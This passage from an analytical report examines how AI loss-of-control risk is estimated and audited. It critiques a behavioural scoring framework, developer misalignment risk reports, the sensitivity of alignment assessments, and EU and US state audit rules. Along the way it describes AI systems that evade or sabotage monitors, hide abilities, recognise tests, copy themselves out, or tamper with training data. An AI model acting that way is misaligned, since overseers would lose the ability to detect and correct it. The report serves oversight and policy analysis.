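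GPT-4.1 also judges afterwards whether the risky act took place. It has more information in this second role, including the full log and a description of the suspicious acts to look for, but a trick that fools it both times would still count as a success for safety. The description of the monitor is inconsistent too. In one passage it audits completed runs, while in others it can intervene or it reviews outputs before the system acts on them. One kind of monitor might be much easier to evade than the other.

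Even a perfect correlation would not make the score a probability of loss of control, which needs a defined event, period and setting, such as one system in use at one company for a year. The score has none of these. Its factors are averages from separate tests, so unlike Carlsmith's premises, they don't follow the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities. The score also doesn't match the failure rate in the simulations, since Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of cases but no system scored above 0.17.

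The researchers call their measure "proximity" to the conditions for loss of control and write that current scores remain below a substantial level. They don't derive that level from anything, so an auditor can't tell how close a score of 0.17 is to danger.

The individual aspect scores may be more useful than the total. When the researchers retrained Qwen3.5-27B on the three motives where it scored worst, its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. Retraining on all five motives reduced the rate by the same amount but lowered general performance more. Telling the monitor which forms of evasion to expect reduced the rate further, to 22%.

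### "Very low" risk in developers' reports

Developers have far more information about their systems than outsiders do, but their reports usually state the risk in words rather than numbers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged that the company's deployed systems posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic reached almost the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. The 2026 assessment covered harm caused largely by the AI system's own actions and excluded misuse by people.

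An important part of the evidence for Opus 4.6 was an alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations designed to detect misaligned behaviour. To conclude from its findings that the risk was "very low", Anthropic had to judge how likely the assessment was to reveal a dangerous problem, how much harm the system could do if the assessment had missed one, and whether monitoring and security would stop it in time.

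METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. The assessment had missed some minor misaligned behaviour, so METR thought similar behaviour might remain undetected. METR was also concerned about evaluation awareness, in which a system detects that it is being tested.

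METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That evidence is relevant, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the system. An auditor should therefore record the estimate at release separately from the estimate some weeks later.

METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI systems automating research, but found that this part did not adequately support its own "very low" rating.

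In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic's new report is much more explicit about its reasoning and describes eight pathways to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, tampering with the training data of future systems, and a system copying itself outside the company.

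For misalignment that arises naturally and follows one of these pathways, the report divides the expected harm into three parts:

- misalignment that Anthropic already knows about
- unknown severe misalignment that affects a system's behaviour in most situations
- unknown severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations

Each part is roughly the chance that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and the chance that safeguards fail. But Anthropic rates most of these quantities in words, so readers can't calculate the result or check it. For unknown misalignment in most situations, for example, it considers the misalignment very unlikely to exist and safeguards only somewhat likely to contain it.

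An auditor can see from the structure that Anthropic's most important claim is that its systems are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Several later claims depend on this one, because Anthropic treats the fact that it hasn't observed severe misalignment as evidence that there is none. If the claim about covert abilities does not hold, an auditor would have to reconsider the ratings for both kinds of unknown misalignment and for the safeguards.

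The argument about safeguards makes a similar assumption. Anthropic expects that a misaligned system would usually make several harmful attempts, monitors would see many of them, and staff would respond after detecting one. If each attempt has a 20% chance of detection and the attempts are independent, the chance of detecting at least one in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But if the system always uses the same method and the monitors can't recognise it, ten attempts may be no easier to detect than one.

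Anthropic acknowledges some of the weak points. It became less confident in one of its arguments after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving its own Mythos 5 model. A parameter record would list the attack as a reason for the change in rating and the unreviewed transcripts as a trigger for another review.

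### How much a clean result is worth

Some invented numbers show why the sensitivity of an assessment matters. Suppose that, before testing, developers put the chance that a system is dangerously misaligned at 5%. The assessment detects such misalignment with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the remaining probability as

0.05 × (1 − *d*) / [0.05 × (1 − *d*) + 0.95]

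| Chance of detecting dangerous misalignment | Probability of misalignment after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.05% |

The same clean result cuts the risk by a factor of ten if detection is 90% reliable, but only by about half if it is 50% reliable. Readers can't tell how much a clean result lowers the risk unless the developer also reports the reliability. The remaining risk also depends on the starting probability. From a prior of 20%, a clean result with 50% reliability leaves a risk of 11%.

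The reliability figure therefore needs its own parameter record. The definition should specify the kind of misalignment, because an assessment that catches open rule-breaking may miss a system that deliberately does poor safety research. It should also specify how much time and access the assessors had, and whether the test conditions resembled real use.

One way to measure reliability is to train some systems to be misaligned and see whether assessors who don't know about the training discover the problem. If they detect 18 of 20, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. In the example above, the probability after a clean result would then be anywhere from 0.06% to 1.6%. This range reflects only the uncertainty from the small number of trials. Someone still has to judge whether misalignment created on purpose is as hard to find as misalignment that arises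 by accident. Anthropic has trained a system to be broadly misaligned, but its misbehaviour was not subtle, so detecting it would be weak evidence that assessors could detect a system that conceals its goals.

Evaluation awareness makes this judgement harder. If systems behave better whenever they recognise a test, assessments will be least reliable for those best at recognising tests. In the behavioural framework, the 13 systems scored an average of 0.71 on situational awareness but only 0.18 on hiding their abilities and 0.21 on sabotaging monitors. Most could often recognise their circumstances, but they acted on that knowledge far less. Assessments of these systems may therefore still be informative, though that could change if later systems more often exploit what they recognise.

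A second assessment helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. If two independent assessments each catch half of dangerous systems, they would miss a quarter between them, and two clean results would reduce the 5% prior to 1.3%. If both rely on the same kind of test and miss the same systems, the probability stays at the 2.6% reached after the first clean result. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that such dependence becomes harder to notice when a safety assessment draws on a very large body of AI-generated research. In most fields, later research or real-world failures expose such errors, but an overly optimistic alignment assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anybody discovers the mistake.

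Other researchers are more optimistic about detection. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog argues that if an early, highly general AI system were misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time, though perhaps only after deployment. The argument covers everything developers might learn before the harm occurs, so it does not support a high reliability figure for tests before release.

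### Bands and confidence in an argument

Assessors can use broad bands instead of exact probabilities, as in the workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues. In the workbook, they trace how each aspect of an AI system, such as its capabilities or the tools it can use, could lead to harm. They also work backwards from possible harms to the aspects that could cause them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes the result as a report card that documents assumptions and records where uncertainty enters.

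Probability bands suit the evidence on loss of control better than a single figure such as 5.1%. A band from 1% to 10% would have covered all the central estimates that Carlsmith gave on different days in 2021. But bands still require judgement, and they widen quickly when the probabilities of successive steps are multiplied. If two steps each have a probability between 1% and 10%, their product lies between 0.01% and 1%, a hundredfold range. Band boundaries can also distort revisions, because a change from 9% to 11% would move an estimate into a higher band, while a larger change from 2% to 9% would not.

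A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases don't aim to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and they think risk models should supply evidence for safety cases. Reviewers can still state how confident they are in each claim and in the argument as a whole.

Suppose an argument depends on eight claims and reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the claims fail independently, the chance that all eight hold is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If they don't, the chance could be as low as 60%, when no two claims ever fail together, or as high as 95%, when all eight always fail together. Someone who reads the claims one at a time could easily be overconfident in the conclusion.

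Confidence in a safety argument is also different from the probability of harm, because a system may be safe even if the argument is wrong. If the risk is 0.1% when the argument holds and 5% when it doesn't, 66% confidence in the argument gives a total risk of about 1.8%. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, which a developer would leave out by publishing only the 0.1% figure.

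### What an auditor can check

An auditor with only public material would reach these grades.

| Test | Carlsmith's estimate | Behavioural framework | Anthropic's risk reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace back | Met for the 2021 estimate, since all six judgements are public. Not met for the 2022 revision. | Partly met. The paper names the source of each task, but gives most systems' scores only in charts. | Partly met. The reports describe the evidence, but the step from evidence to a rating is a judgement. |
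| Recompute | Met for the 5%. Not met for the revised figure. | Partly met. The formula is clear, but an auditor has to read the inputs off charts. | Not met. Ratings in words give an auditor nothing to recalculate. |
| Trace forward | Met. A reader who raises premise 1 to 95% gets 7.5%. | Partly met. The weight of every task is clear, but exact new scores require the original results. | Partly met. The August report shows which claims depend on one another, but not how far a rating would change. |

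Carlsmith's estimate has the best grades and the least empirical evidence, while Anthropic's reports have the reverse.

### Whether to state a number at all

The general dispute over elicited probabilities also applies to loss of control. Carlsmith's central estimate could vary tenfold with his mood, which is a good reason not to base a law on it. Readers may also remember "5%" and forget the caveats, or mistake a loss-of-control score of 0.17 for a 17% chance of disaster.

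Carlsmith gave numbers anyway because he thought a phrase like "significant risk" would communicate less and make productive disagreement harder. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, so it is hard to use for setting thresholds or choosing between safeguards. For example, when Anthropic changed its rating to "low", outsiders couldn't tell from the words whether the estimated risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

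Developers can measure how often assessors find planted problems and how much of a system's activity the monitors cover, so they have little reason to describe these parts of a risk estimate only in words. They can't measure the prior probability of dangerous misalignment in the same way, so it would be more honest to give a wide range than a single figure.

If a developer puts the prior probability of misalignment between 1% and 20% and the reliability of its assessment between 50% and 90%, a clean result leaves a probability of misalignment between 0.1% and 11%. That range is too wide to show that a system is safe, but it helps the developer decide what to work on. If experiments established that the assessment was 90% reliable for the kind of misalignment in question, the upper end would fall from 11% to 2.4%, even without agreement on the prior.

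## What auditors may demand and what developers may withhold

The main rules on frontier AI allow a developer to rate a risk as "low" without publishing a number. The European Union and three American states call for risk assessments, and six companies made safety pledges at the White House in September 2026, but none of these rules or pledges requires a probability for each step of a scenario. An auditor who wants to see those probabilities has to rely on developers' broader duties to keep documents and explain conclusions. The table shows how far those duties extended in early October 2026.

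| Rule | What it calls for | Does it reach individual parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Risk modelling, a risk estimate and a report to the regulator | Partly. It covers evaluation results in detail, but the risk estimate may be a single word. |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Risk assessments and public disclosures about them | No, only the existence of an assessment and an outline of it |
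| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar disclosures, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Only for the auditor, and only where checking compliance requires it |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards for verification organisations and a registry of evaluators | No, they regulate the auditors |
| White House accord | Voluntary monitoring and work with an outside auditor or evaluator | No |

### The European code

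The most detailed duties are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to meet binding obligations under the AI Act. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the people who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

Measure 3.3 commits signatories to modelling each systemic risk with methods that are at least "state of the art". The glossary describes risk modelling as specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise, so a diagram without numbers could qualify. Measure 3.4 adds an estimate of probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros, but it can also be a score such as "moderate" or a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high".

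Before releasing a model, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. Among other things, this Model Report has to contain:

- the results of the risk modelling, and the risk estimates with a justification
- assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model
- all evaluation results relevant to the risk, with the tasks and the scoring method
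- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks
- foreseeable conditions under which the reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold

This covers much of what a parameter record would contain for a benchmark score, but far less of the judgement that turns the score into a probability. The European Commission's text calls for evaluations that other researchers could reproduce with the same data and code, but it sets no such standard for risk estimates. A developer could let the AI Office rerun a hacking benchmark and still give only one sentence on why the result implies a "moderate" risk. The estimate may not affect the decision to release, because Measure 4.1 bases the tiers of acceptable risk on capabilities and makes risk estimates an optional addition.

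The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. They must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. They must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment, but the wording doesn't clearly apply the ten-year period to these. A developer could therefore discard an expert's reasons for choosing 0.4 long before the benchmark results.

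Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can request documents and information, evaluate a model itself and fine its developer. It could ask about a single parameter, but a developer that rated the risk in words may have no parameters to hand over.

### State laws and the White House accord

SB 53 and the RAISE Act generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Typical duties include transparency reports, risk assessments and incident reports. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that SB 53, like the EU's rules, largely leaves the assessment method undefined.

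Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois followed the same template. Illinois also added independent audits, which have no counterpart in the California and New York laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

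The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks and reports. One of these rules requires the developer to follow its own published framework. If the developer has promised in that framework to use a quantitative risk model with a source for every input, an auditor could report a missing source as a deviation. The auditor has little ground for demanding probabilities if the developer promised only a review by experts. Developers can therefore influence how deep the audit goes by choosing what to promise.

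Auditors may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may make them read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor can trace a number to its source under these conditions. Recomputing a simulated result would be much harder unless the developer lets the auditor run the code on its machines.

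Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general get only the redacted version, even if they ask for access. The auditor may thus see more than the regulator, whereas in Europe the AI Office gets the full Model Report. The act gives the state no explicit right to demand an unredacted audit report, though the Illinois General Assembly exempted such reports from freedom-of-information requests in case the state comes to hold any.

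The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the redacted information for five years. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit duty covers, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue.

In September 2026 California's governor signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit and whether evaluators should work inside the leading companies. A bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would make testing a federal requirement. Illinois could accept compliance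 with a federal law in place of its own act only if that law requires equivalent audits.

The White House accord is the least specific of these texts. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR mentions no commitment to document individual estimates.

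### Reasons for keeping numbers private

A detailed model of an attack could help an attacker. If it shows that novices usually fail at one step and that AI makes that step much easier, an attacker can learn from it where to use AI. The danger depends on the subject. SaferAI took many of its ransomware baselines from public surveys and reports, so criminals would learn little from them. An equally detailed model of a biological attack could be far more useful to an attacker.

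Experts may want anonymity, for instance to keep a client from learning that they expect its product to help criminals. A label such as "Expert 4" hides their identity from most readers. But in a panel of nine, a job title and an employer can identify someone, and an auditor needs to know the employer.

Evaluation tasks also lose their value if AI systems train on them, so outside evaluators may want to keep their tasks from the developer as well as the public. The European code bars signatories from training on these evaluators' test inputs and outputs, or storing and analysing them, without permission. An auditor tracing a probability back to such a test might therefore have to get the tasks from the evaluator, because the developer doesn't have them.

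Developers also fear liability. Suppose a company writes down a 5% chance that criminals will use its system for a certain kind of attack, releases the system, and the attack happens. The victims' lawyers would want that document. A company that had written "low" would be easier to defend, so developers who fear lawsuits have a reason to prefer vague ratings to numbers that an auditor can check.

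Existing rules give developers some protection. The Illinois General Assembly prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Under the European code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Neither provision clearly protects a developer whose honest estimate is later used as evidence in a claim for damages.

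Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding the numbers in a misuse model, although both the European code and the Illinois act recognise commercial secrecy. Most parameters in SaferAI's models describe criminals and their victims. One example is the share of small companies with good backups, which is not the AI developer's secret. Details of how a developer trains its systems or filters requests may well be valuable to competitors.

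### Tiered disclosure

Experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* proposed that developers share the main insights from a risk model widely, but reserve detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Each body's access would depend on its legal mandate and security clearance. The experts also suggested safe harbours, which would protect those who disclose a risk in good faith before a safeguard is in place from legal or reputational consequences. Without this protection, developers have good reason not to disclose risks they find.

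Some workshop participants wanted developers to produce at least the baseline risk models, and outside evaluators to check, challenge or extend them with independent information. This division would make it harder for one organisation's mistake to affect both the model and the audit. The workshop report also lists random assignment of evaluators to developers as a research topic, since it would stop a company from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

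One of the workshop's suggestions conflicts with traceability. Participants thought that a model's structure may often be more useful to share than its parameter values, because the values are more sensitive and less likely to apply elsewhere. This makes sense for other modellers, who can reuse a list of attack steps for hospitals or banks but not a probability estimated for small companies with poor backups. But an auditor needs to see the values to check whether they are justified.

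In the invented ransomware model, the same structure can produce different totals. Suppose the developer publishes only a diagram, in which AI raises the chance of success at the third step, the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage. If the last three rise as before, raising the chance at the third step from 0.25 to 0.26 gives an expected loss of about $16.5 million a year, while raising it to 0.4 gives $25.3 million. The diagram is the same in both cases, so a reader can object to a missing step or a wrong arrow but can't tell which total to believe.

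Ranges would be a reasonable compromise for many parameters. Stating that the chance lies between 0.3 and 0.5 gives an attacker almost no useful information, but if the other values are public and fixed, a reader can still calculate that the expected loss lies between $19 million and $31.7 million.

### One record, three readers

The table applies tiered disclosure to the invented record for the 0.4. It assumes that the developer treats the exact value as sensitive, that an accredited auditor can inspect everything under a confidentiality agreement, and that the regulator gets a full summary and can ask for the files.

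| Part of the record | Public reader | Accredited auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Chance that criminals who have broken into a small company can encrypt its files with help from AI | The full definition, including the administrator's password, the benchmark level and the backups | The full definition |
| Value | Between 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.40, with the fitted distribution | 0.40, with a 90% range of 0.17 to 0.66 |
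| Source | A benchmark and five experts | Benchmark version 1.2, the results file and the elicitation workbook | Benchmark version 1.2, with the files on request |
| Individual estimates | None | All five: 0.28, 0.33, 0.37, 0.42 and 0.60 | The lowest and highest, with the rest on request |
| Experts | Five specialists, one with a financial interest | Names and employers | Labels A to E, and E's interest |
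| Reasons and dissent | One expert expects AI to repair the attackers' tools, and four disagree | The experts' complete notes and the change that B made after review | A summary of both positions and of the review |
| Expiry and dependent results | Review if AI solves level 5 tasks or companies separate their backups. Affects the expected loss. | The same conditions, with every dependent parameter | The same as the auditor |

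Only the auditor can immediately recalculate the expected loss without E's estimate. The regulator could do so after requesting the other estimates. The public reader knows that one expert had a financial interest but can't tell whether it mattered.

An auditor could narrow that gap by publishing the grades for each parameter without the values. A reader who saw "Trace back met, recompute partly met, with full access to the files" would learn that the auditor had seen the five estimates and found a step missing. The reader would have to trust the auditor, so it matters who the auditor is and who pays for the audit.

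### Who would do the audits

Under the European code, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The Illinois General Assembly prohibits audits if the auditor or developer has a financial interest in the other. It lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rule prevents developers from openly buying good results, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit they are careful because they want companies to let them back in.

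Bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis had a similar flaw, since sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Pooled payment would weaken the financial tie between evaluators and developers, but developers would still control access to their systems.

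An evaluator can depend on a developer without being paid by it. NPR reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, but METR has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models encourage it to stay on good terms with them. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote its AI tools. The workshop's rule that auditors may not audit developers they provide services to would probably exclude Accenture, though its evaluators may get better access than anyone else outside Anthropic.

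Most evaluators also get little time. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but received four, so it reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, recommends at least 20 business days in many cases, and under the European code, the same period is appropriate for most evaluations. According to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, companies often give evaluators only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

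Auditing a risk model would take time on top of testing the AI system. One person would need about ten working days to read the language model's 500 estimates for SaferAI's ransomware scenario at ten minutes each, not counting time to check baselines or code. An auditor with four days would have to examine a sample.

Auditing a cyber risk model also requires an understanding of attacks, AI evaluations and statistics, and the workshop participants noted that few people know both a risk domain and AI well. Regulators compete with AI companies for these people. When the European Commission published its code, the experts who led the drafting urged it to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and raise pay. They described the existing staff as exceptional but few, with so many urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

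Stricter legal duties might give evaluators more bargaining power. Bauer-Kahan argues that such duties can also prevent companies from testing only for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law requires it. Both could be right about the Illinois audits. From 2028 a large developer will have to give an auditor access, but it can make the audit easier by publishing a framework that commits it to very little.
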